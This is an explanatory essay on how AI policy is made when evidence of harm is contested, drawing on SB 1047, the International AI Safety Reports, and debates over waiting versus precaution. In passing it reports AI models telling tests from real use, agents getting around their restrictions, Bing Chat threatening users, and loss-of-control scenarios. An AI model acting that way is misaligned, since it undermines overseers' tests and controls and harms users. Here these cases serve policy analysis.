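# How AI policy gets made when evidence of harm is contested or absent

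## What counts as evidence of harm from AI

Legislators often have to decide what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has measured the harm it does. In May 2019 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8 to 1 to bar city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. The police department said it was not using the technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. Five years later California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom (2024) wrote in the veto message that a state law might well be warranted, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence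 and science".

Complete evidence of harm from an AI system would show that the system injures people or their interests, how often it does so, and how that compares with what people would have used instead. Most of the evidence that reaches legislators covers only one of these three points.

### Rates and comparisons

Estimating how often AI causes harm requires a denominator, the total number of uses. In a hypothetical case, a hotline receives 500 reports in a year of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The reported rate is one in 2,000 if people asked the chatbot a million medical questions that year, but one in two million if they asked a billion. The 500 reports are probably an undercount, since many people never call a hotline.

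Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools or human practice already pose. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 500 times, and people using a search engine get equally dangerous advice once in 2,000 searches. If the chatbot answered a million questions, it is as risky per question as the search engine. If it answered a billion, it is a thousand times safer. But a chatbot that only matches the search engine's rate can raise the total number of injuries if it is so convenient that people ask ten times as many questions. People who argue about marginal risk sometimes mean the risk per use and sometimes the total, and a tool can lower the first while raising the second.

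### The kinds of evidence, strongest first

Only a measured outcome with a comparison group can cover all three parts. Researchers follow people exposed to a system and similar people who were not, ideally assigning them at random, and the difference between the groups is the effect. This takes years, and the result may not hold elsewhere. *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine* (Cairney and Oliver, 2017) describes a US programme of nurse visits to first-time mothers that had been through trials since 1977 and held a top evidence rating. England extended it to 9,000 mothers, and the first evaluation there was unfavourable. The problem is worse for AI, because the product in the trial may be off the market by the time the results appear.

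An audit of real decisions uses an organisation's records to compare how groups of people fared. The records include everyone who was considered, so the auditor can calculate each group's selection rate. One common measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a hiring tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6. A US rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The audit does not show whether the gap has a legitimate explanation, or whether the managers who used to read the applications treated men and women more equally.

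Researchers can run laboratory tests, which give a system set tasks under controlled conditions, before anyone is hurt. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. This is worrying, but the experiments compared only plans, and actual attempts to build such weapons still require substantial resources and expertise. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a clean result may be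 weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

A striking case is a single reported incident that draws attention to a harm. It ranks below a laboratory test here because it doesn't show how common the harm is, and because journalists report what is unusual. This ranking is debatable, since a case, unlike a laboratory test, proves that the harm can happen to an actual person.

Forecasts and expert judgement rank last as evidence of harm because they contain no observed harm, but they are the only kind available for an event with no precedent. The weakness of this evidence shows in how widely experts disagree. Bengio found that some experts considered it implausible that humans would lose control of AI systems within several years, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. People can at least check a forecast later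 if it gives a date and a probability.

### Four situations that look alike from a legislature

"There is no proof" can describe very different states of affairs.

Sometimes people have measured a harm but dispute what the measurements mean, as with employment. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, and others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly.

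Sometimes a harm is well documented but nobody has measured how often it happens. No one seriously doubts that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio noted that incident reports were common but reliable statistics on their frequency were lacking. A year later, the second edition still found only limited systematic data on prevalence and severity. More incident reports will not show how common these harms are unless someone collects the data systematically.

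In other cases nobody can count the harms. A person might ask a chatbot about a symptom, get a confident but false answer and delay seeing a doctor, and may never learn that the answer was wrong. The developer has the conversation and the doctor sees the medical outcome, but neither has both. Bengio found known cases of harm from unreliable answers but little evidence of how widespread the problem is. Open-weight models make harms harder to count because anyone can download their central components and run them without a developer monitoring their use.

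Finally, the harm may not have happened. The standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

Waiting has a different effect in each of these situations. Another year of employment statistics will probably narrow the dispute about jobs. Another year of scams will produce more stories, but not a measure of how common scams are unless a government pays for a survey. Time alone will not produce evidence about the misled patient, because different parties hold the records. For loss of control, conclusive evidence might come only when it happens.

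### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who must decide before the evidence is clear face what the two editions of the International AI Safety Report call the "evidence dilemma". In the 2025 edition, Bengio weighed the risk that early measures prove ineffective or unnecessary against the risk that waiting leaves society unprepared, or makes mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The 2026 edition is slightly more critical of early action. In it, Bengio and colleagues warn of interventions that are "ineffective or even harmful" and that may become entrenched. Neither edition recommends any policy.

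The 2026 edition treats harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as better established, citing what Bengio and colleagues call robust empirical evidence. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still unclear how much harm AI adds, because defenders use the same tools and the experts could not say which side gains more. Such evidence establishes that a harm exists but may not show how large it is, as with the scams.

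For other risks, the evidence is partial. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but manipulation outside experiments is documented and not widespread. Early studies suggest that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, a much lower standard than proof of harm. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

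This sorting of risks by evidence is incomplete and changes quickly. The second edition deliberately covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it no longer includes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms a year earlier, and their absence reflects the new edition's scope. In January 2025, AI-enabled hacking was among the risks with only gradually emerging evidence. Thirteen months later, cybersecurity was one of the two examples of robust evidence.

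*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan on the risks of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of task), takes a middle course between acting early and waiting for evidence. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that "observe and mitigate" is not a viable option for severe harms. It therefore proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is evidence about the capabilities they depend on. This helps a good deal, but someone still has to decide which risks can safely wait, which raises the original question on a smaller scale.

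### How a bill passes without proof

Political scientists who study lawmaking describe proof of harm as one resource among several, and often not the decisive one. This process is less tidy than the one in the dilemma, where a policymaker weighs evidence. It usually has four steps.

John Kingdon's 1984 study of US federal policymaking, the starting point for most of this work, describes three more or less independent "streams": problems, proposals and politics. Major change becomes possible when they meet during a brief "policy window". Statistics can draw attention to a problem, but often it also takes an event. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters and industrial accidents, wrote the standard definition of such a "focusing event", quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). It is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, is concentrated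 on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

The definition of a focusing event does not match the ranking of evidence. Rare, sudden events draw attention but are poor evidence of how common a harm is. An audit might catch a small loss spread across millions of people, but such a loss has almost none of the listed features. The definition also includes events that only reveal a *possible* harm, so a lawmaker can respond to a focusing event in which nobody was injured.

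Most such events do not change policy. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many disasters fail to set off robust mobilisation, that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience more often has to build up over several events. School shootings in the United States dominate the political agenda but seldom change the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

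*An advocate has a text ready.* Attention moves on faster than anyone can draft a good law, so the proposals that succeed usually predate the event. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". For example, Fortune (2019) reported that an attorney for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, helped draft the San Francisco ordinance. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) lists the tests that Kingdon thought a proposal had to pass, none of which concerns the size of the problem. The proposal must be technically feasible, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public and stand a reasonable chance with elected officials.

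Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith built their "advocacy coalition framework" in the 1980s around groups that share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate for a decade or more. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) lists information as one of a coalition's six resources, along with legal authority, public opinion, supporters who can be mobilised, money and skilled leadership. Coalitions use information to argue with opponents and to rally their own side. The groups behind a particular bill are often more loosely connected than Sabatier's coalitions and back it for different reasons. They can win a vote without agreeing on what the harm is or how large it is.

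A proposal that reaches the agenda becomes law only if its opponents fail to block it. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) reviews work that splits Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal or commitment, and a decision window, in which party numbers, bargaining and veto power determine whether it is adopted. San Francisco's ordinance met minimal local opposition, according to Fortune. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Opponents can succeed without winning the argument over evidence. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that after an event, groups often work to expand the issue or contain it. Containing it can be enough, because the window closes by itself.

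Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

Cairney and Oliver argue against reading the four steps as a complaint about ignorant politicians. They say researchers wrongly expect lawmakers to share their hierarchy of evidence, when legislatures also exist to turn competing values into decisions. They separate uncertainty, a lack of information, from ambiguity, the fact that people can understand the same problem in several ways. Studies reduce uncertainty, but resolving ambiguity takes persuasion, and how people understand a problem determines which studies they ask for. For example, people can see police face-matching as a question about error rates or about the power of the state, and no accuracy test will resolve that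 ambiguity. The debate over Senate Bill 1047 involved a similar ambiguity about the word "empirical" itself. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any implication that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

Measurement still matters, but in a more limited way than researchers tend to hope. Sabatier's framework predicts that opposing coalitions learn from each other more readily when accepted numbers exist and when the conflict is moderate. It also predicts that evidence that doesn't persuade opponents can still change policy by persuading brokers, who mainly want a workable settlement. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results from studies of learning between coalitions, and the prediction about brokers is among the least tested.

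## The case for waiting until harm is measured

Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" belongs to a broader position, which its holders usually call evidence-based AI policy. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Every binding rule costs something, whether in compliance work, in products that companies decide not to release or in start-ups that never start.
2. Rules that come before anyone has measured a harm aim at guesses, and so they miss harms that people actually suffer.
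3. Rules are hard to undo, including the bad ones.
4. Existing law already covers much of the misuse of AI, such as fraud and discrimination.
5. Legislators should therefore hold off on binding limits until there is evidence of marginal risk.

A person can accept the case for waiting without believing that AI is safe. In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, the think tank International Center for Law & Economics recommends "strategic forbearance" because of the "option value" of waiting for better information before imposing irreversible costs.

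A made-up example shows how option value works. A rule would cost $10 million a year, and the harm it would prevent is equally likely to be $30 million a year or nothing. A study will settle which it is within a year. If legislators pass the rule now and can never repeal it, the average gain is $5 million a year (half of $30 million, minus the cost). If they wait, they gain nothing in the first year, but afterwards they pass the rule only if the harm is real, for an average gain of $10 million a year. Waiting therefore gives up $5 million in the first year and gains an extra $5 million every year after that.

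The result reverses if legislators can easily repeal the rule once the study is out, because passing it at once also secures the first year's gain. It also reverses if the study never arrives, because waiting then gains nothing. So the argument depends heavily on premise 3. It also assumes, though its holders rarely say so, that the evidence will arrive in time if legislators wait.

### Who wants to wait, and for what

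Opponents of Senate Bill 1047 included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation (Roll Call, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, explained her objections in a letter of August 7, 2024 to Scott Wiener, the bill's author (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the bill tied developers' duties and liability to testing standards that did not exist yet. She also argued that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks", for which there was little scientific evidence, while largely ignoring discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. Eight days later Lofgren and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying they saw "very little public safety benefit" in it (Government Technology, *Members of U.S.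 Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*).

Lofgren did not want every measure to wait. In another letter, to the speaker of the state assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed a new requirement that developers report publicly.

Newsom was less committed to waiting for measured harm than his veto suggests. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, and the public would have a false sense of security. He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities, a study of where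 the technology is heading rather than of harm already done. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom commissioned, similarly accepts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harms.

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published an academic version of this case, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They did not define "highly committal", but they clearly did not mean all regulation. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, suggested that a registry of capable models might be useful, and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible because they expected much riskier models in the near future.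 They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still agree on what to do if certain signs appeared.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the strictest position. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) opposes any departure from existing regulation until the marginal risks are understood, and suggests that the best policy for human welfare might be to invest aggressively in AI "rather than to encumber it". Casado acknowledged at a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Fortune, 2024).

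The position still has defenders after two years of rapid progress in AI. In September 2026, after an Anthropic safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Daniel Castro replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that there was no empirical basis for any such number. Castro supports research, testing and monitoring but not a slowdown, partly because more capable AI could itself help researchers find flaws and test safeguards. In June, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, restated its principles, which begin with checking whether existing regulations already cover the concern. Cato's Juan Londoño sounds more open to legislation, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) sees a chance for light-touch rules that address "core concerns". Writing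 in the Washington Examiner, Londoño explained the light touch as avoiding rigid rules before people fully understand the technology's benefits, whereas the evidence Lofgren found missing was about harms. If uncertainty about either benefits or harms counts against a rule, very few rules will pass.

### What rules cost, and whether they last

Rules cost something, but how much varies a great deal. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) uses the example of privacy law. More than 20 US states have passed differing comprehensive privacy standards, and small firms suffer most because they spread the fixed cost of complying over fewer customers. This is good evidence against having 20 inconsistent laws, but weaker evidence against any one of them.

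Lofgren also cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all developers. He wrote that companies had also threatened to leave over California's privacy law but had not left, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House to do the testing the bill required.

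*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the most thorough critique of the waiting view, generalises this point. It distinguishes substantive rules, such as bans on food ingredients, from process rules, such as nutrition labels, which usually cost much less. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they reject it as a reason to postpone process rules. The numbered argument still holds, since it concerns only binding limits, but it loses most of its force against duties to test or report.

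Premise 3, on the permanence of laws, is weaker wherever legislators are willing to write expiry dates into them. Having no rule can also be hard to undo, because companies build products and hire staff on the assumption that an activity is legal, which gives them a reason to fight any later limit.

### Aiming at guesses

People who favor waiting cite several past false alarms. Casado recalls that many people thought GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, was too dangerous to release, and that others expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 US presidential election. Castro cites older fears that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world, a scenario known as "grey goo", and that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole.

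*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues against basing policy on guesses about the chance of human extinction from AI. It considers three ways to justify such a probability, two of which are past frequency and a reliable theory. Insurers use past frequency for car accidents, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction from AI. Astronomers have a theory that lets them estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

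That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38%. The top quarter of AI experts put it at 12% or more, and the bottom quarter of specialists put it close to zero. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

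A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but reports 1% for anything less likely than that, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence using a standard scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts.

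Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such risk estimates, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The state owes people a justification before it limits their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want limits.

This discredits the risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They had left their argument for that claim to a later essay. Without usable estimates on either side, the decision depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which is a judgment about legitimate government rather than a finding about AI.

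Castro's argument has a similar gap. Castro says extinction depends on a long chain of assumptions: AI becomes vastly more capable, acquires goals that conflict with ours, gains autonomy and resources, escapes detection or containment, and overcomes every remaining obstacle. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is about 33%. How improbable the chain is therefore depends on the same kind of guess that Castro objects to.

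Some warnings dismissed as false alarms also look more credible now. Casado wrote in December 2024 that models far more powerful than GPT-2 had been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". By September 2026 Castro, who is not an alarmist, was citing frontier models' demonstrated ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities as a reason for an urgent national cyber defence programme. A defender of waiting can fairly reply that the method worked, because the recommendation changed when the evidence came in. But the change took less than two years, which is a short time for a legislature that starts drafting only once it has the evidence.

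The claim that early rules crowd out action on harms people already suffer fits Senate Bill 1047 badly. Wiener pointed out that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions, and that several companies opposing Senate Bill 1047 also opposed some or all of them. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto. People who demand evidence also disagree about which harms have it. Lofgren found "ample evidence" of AI discrimination, while Jacob Helberg, whom Casper and colleagues quote as another advocate of waiting, called regulating it "a solution in search of a problem".

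### How far existing law reaches

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most supposedly new AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form, and that courts can already hold developers responsible through negligence and product liability. Lofgren and Eshoo made a narrower version of this argument about chemical and biological weapons, preferring federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them. Such controls work whether or not the attacker used AI, and even if the attacker used a model that California cannot regulate.

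This is persuasive for weapons, because an attacker has to obtain something physical. Lawsuits are less dependable. They require a victim who knows what happened, so a patient who never learns that a chatbot's answer was wrong will not sue. They also require documents, which the defendant usually holds. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who put safety concerns in emails, because an opposing lawyer may use them in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer written records of its own risks. Relying on lawsuits can therefore reduce the evidence that legislators are waiting for.

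### Whether the evidence will arrive

Casper and colleagues object mainly to the unstated premise. They argue that the available evidence about AI is skewed, so a legislature that waits for evidence will systematically neglect certain problems.

Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Legal duties to report have not fully solved this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident, involving the shared software library RubyGems, that OpenAI did not report to European regulators, possibly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

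Some effects are also harder to measure. Developers can train a language model not to make openly hateful statements and check whether the training worked, but subtler associations between groups and traits persist and are harder to detect. A 2024 study that Casper and colleagues cite found that scores on many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general ability.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

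Finally, the industry that regulation would affect pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point taken money from or worked for big technology companies.

The first two points are the strongest, because waiting will not produce the information they describe. The funding point is harder to assess, because it shows a motive for bias but not how far the results are wrong. Bias can also run the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting its risks.

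Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen people who signed the paper by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. A note added to the paper in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. The signatories should have disclosed these ties, because legislators reading the paper deserved to know about them. The omission doesn't make the paper's argument wrong, and the paper's support for transparency requirements is some evidence against the idea that it was a front for industry.

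It is also unclear what legislators should wait for, because "marginal risk" has more than one definition. Bommasani and colleagues use the term in its ordinary sense, while Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. Under Casado's definition, AI that tripled the amount of ordinary fraud might not count, because fraud is not a new class of risk.

How risky a model appears depends on what it is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers measuring their models against human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is 10% riskier than the last, every release looks acceptable compared with the one before, and after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the baseline in advance, but those who argue for waiting rarely propose one.

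### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more evidence. Casper and colleagues compare a passage from the California representatives' 2024 letter with two earlier statements that closely resemble it. A cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965 urged Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". In a 1990 paper, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

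The resemblance is uncomfortable, but past abuse of the standard does not make Lofgren wrong to use it. In the tobacco case, Congress also already had evidence of harm, because the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer before the doctor testified. The tobacco case shows that an industry can dispute existing evidence and keep its own findings private. That is a good reason to make companies disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to limit a product before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

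Green's remark also goes too far. If asking for proof is always a delaying tactic, nobody can ever turn down a proposed rule for lack of evidence, not even a rule against grey goo, and people can invent hazards much faster than anyone can rule them out. Legislators need some way to tell a risk worth acting on from one that somebody has merely described, and one way is to check whether any part of it has been demonstrated. Castro concedes that researchers have demonstrated pieces of the loss-of-control chain in controlled settings, including AI agents that found ways around their restrictions, whereas nobody ever demonstrated part of a grey goo disaster. Wiener made a similar argument about biological weapons, citing the developers' own reports that their models might help people make them. Such evidence is still far short of measured harm, and much of the dispute between Wiener and Lofgren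 was over whether it was enough.

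## The case for acting before harm is measured

Legislators who pass a rule before anyone has measured the harm can defend it on three grounds. They can argue from precaution that the harm might be so bad that waiting for proof would be reckless. They can argue from rights that the practice wrongs people even if it rarely injures them. They can also argue from democratic choice that the people who have to live with a technology may set rules for it without first measuring the harm. Advocates often conflate these arguments, although each needs different support.

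### Precaution

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which came out of a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

The weak version of the precautionary principle commits governments to very little. It applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible and the measure is worth its cost, and it rules out only one excuse for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions a truism, but a useful one, because well-organised private groups exploit the public's wish for certainty. Sunstein suggests matching the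 response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence disclosure requirements, and still stronger evidence controls.

Environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, produced a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998. It covers threats to health or the environment even if they are neither serious nor irreversible, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Most people who want AI rules to wait could accept the Rio text but would reject the Wingspread version.

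Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, tried to build a strong version that applies to very few things. They confine it to "ruin", a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as human extinction. The argument has four steps:

1. A small chance of ruin grows with repetition. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin within *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That comes to 63% after 10,000 rounds and more than 99% after 50,000.
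2. Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is effectively infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.
3. Nobody can learn about ruin from experience, because the first case is also the last.
4. So anyone who proposes an activity that might cause ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and until then nobody should go ahead.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, and it weakens the case for waiting more than anything else in the argument. A period without visible harm can also mislead people about disasters far less severe than extinction. Taleb and colleagues point out that stable economic data from the 1980s onwards reassured people about the financial system until the crash of 2008. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, explains how this can happen. Banks gradually held less cash, but a bank that ran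 short could borrow from another, so nothing failed visibly enough to prompt stricter rules. Vredenburgh thinks some AI risks could build up in this way when companies and governments come to depend on connected systems.

Step 1 holds only if the risk from each new model doesn't shrink quickly. If developers learned enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, a risk that started at 1 in 10,000 would never add up to more than 2 in 10,000, however many models they built. Whether AI developers learn that fast is an empirical question.

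Step 2 treats ruin as infinitely bad, which makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of it exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance, so the argument gives no way to rank the two. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, because trillions of small variations have occurred in nature over billions of years and life has survived. This answer covers trivial acts such as scratching one's nose, but a new technology has no such track record.

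"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" is selective about where the principle applies. It exempts vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power because the harm would stay local, but holds that genetically modified crops fall "squarely" under the principle because the plants spread and almost everyone eats them. Ten years later, Sunstein wrote that the crops looked badly out of date as an example for this kind of argument. That is a reason to be a little less confident that AI belongs in the category of ruin.

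Taleb and colleagues argue that governments should do more about a danger when models of it are uncertain, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely, and only the bad extreme is permanent. People who distrust such a model often conclude that governments should do less. If Taleb and colleagues are right, disagreement among experts about extinction from AI is not reassuring.

### Sunstein's objection, and narrower versions

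Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Genetically modified crops might cause harm, so the principle forbids growing them, but banning them might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition, so it forbids the ban too. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to others, such as heat waves. In AI policy, a committee can hear from a patient whom a chatbot misled, but not from one whom a banned chatbot would have helped, because that patient will never know it.

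The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. It contrasts drilling offshore oil wells, which risks catastrophe, with saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk. This is a fair reply, but finding out that the risks are unequal requires comparing them, as Sunstein recommends.

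Sunstein limits his support for precaution to catastrophic risks. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), he defends special precautions against worst cases, partly because politicians put off measures that have immediate costs but much later benefits. His reasoning is clearest in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024). Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. One rule for such situations is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

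Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains they give up by being cautious.

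The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that tried to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might also have nothing left to spend on dangers that are nearly certain. Yet Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, considers strong protective measures reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he names AI as an example. He writes "well, so be it" of the possibility that society ends up taking too many precautions.

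*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) used maximin to defend Senate Bill 1047 about two weeks before Newsom vetoed it. Tokson, a law professor, was responding to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Maximin is a rule for making decisions without reliable probabilities, so showing that the estimates are unreliable does not defeat it.

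Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask how anyone knows that the threat is realistic. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, well above the experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Tokson also breaks the scenario into parts with precedents: machines that already beat people at narrow tasks, a program that learned to "sort" data by deleting it, and animals that died out when a more capable species arrived. Tokson suggests multiplying the probabilities of the parts, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses that go into it. Still, the precedents are enough to show that the threat deserves attention, which takes much less evidence than estimating its size.

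The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) adds that people can foresee some disasters that have no recent precedent. Its example is Mount St. Helens, which geologists were reasonably confident would erupt for the first time in over a century. The example is weaker than it looks because geologists had the kind of working theory that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI. It is also a single warning that came true, so it doesn't show how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

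Precaution limited to catastrophic risks supports some AI rules much better than others. Testing a very expensive model before release sacrifices few benefits, so Gardiner's condition about gains roughly holds. A permanent ban on more capable AI would give up large benefits, so its supporters need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

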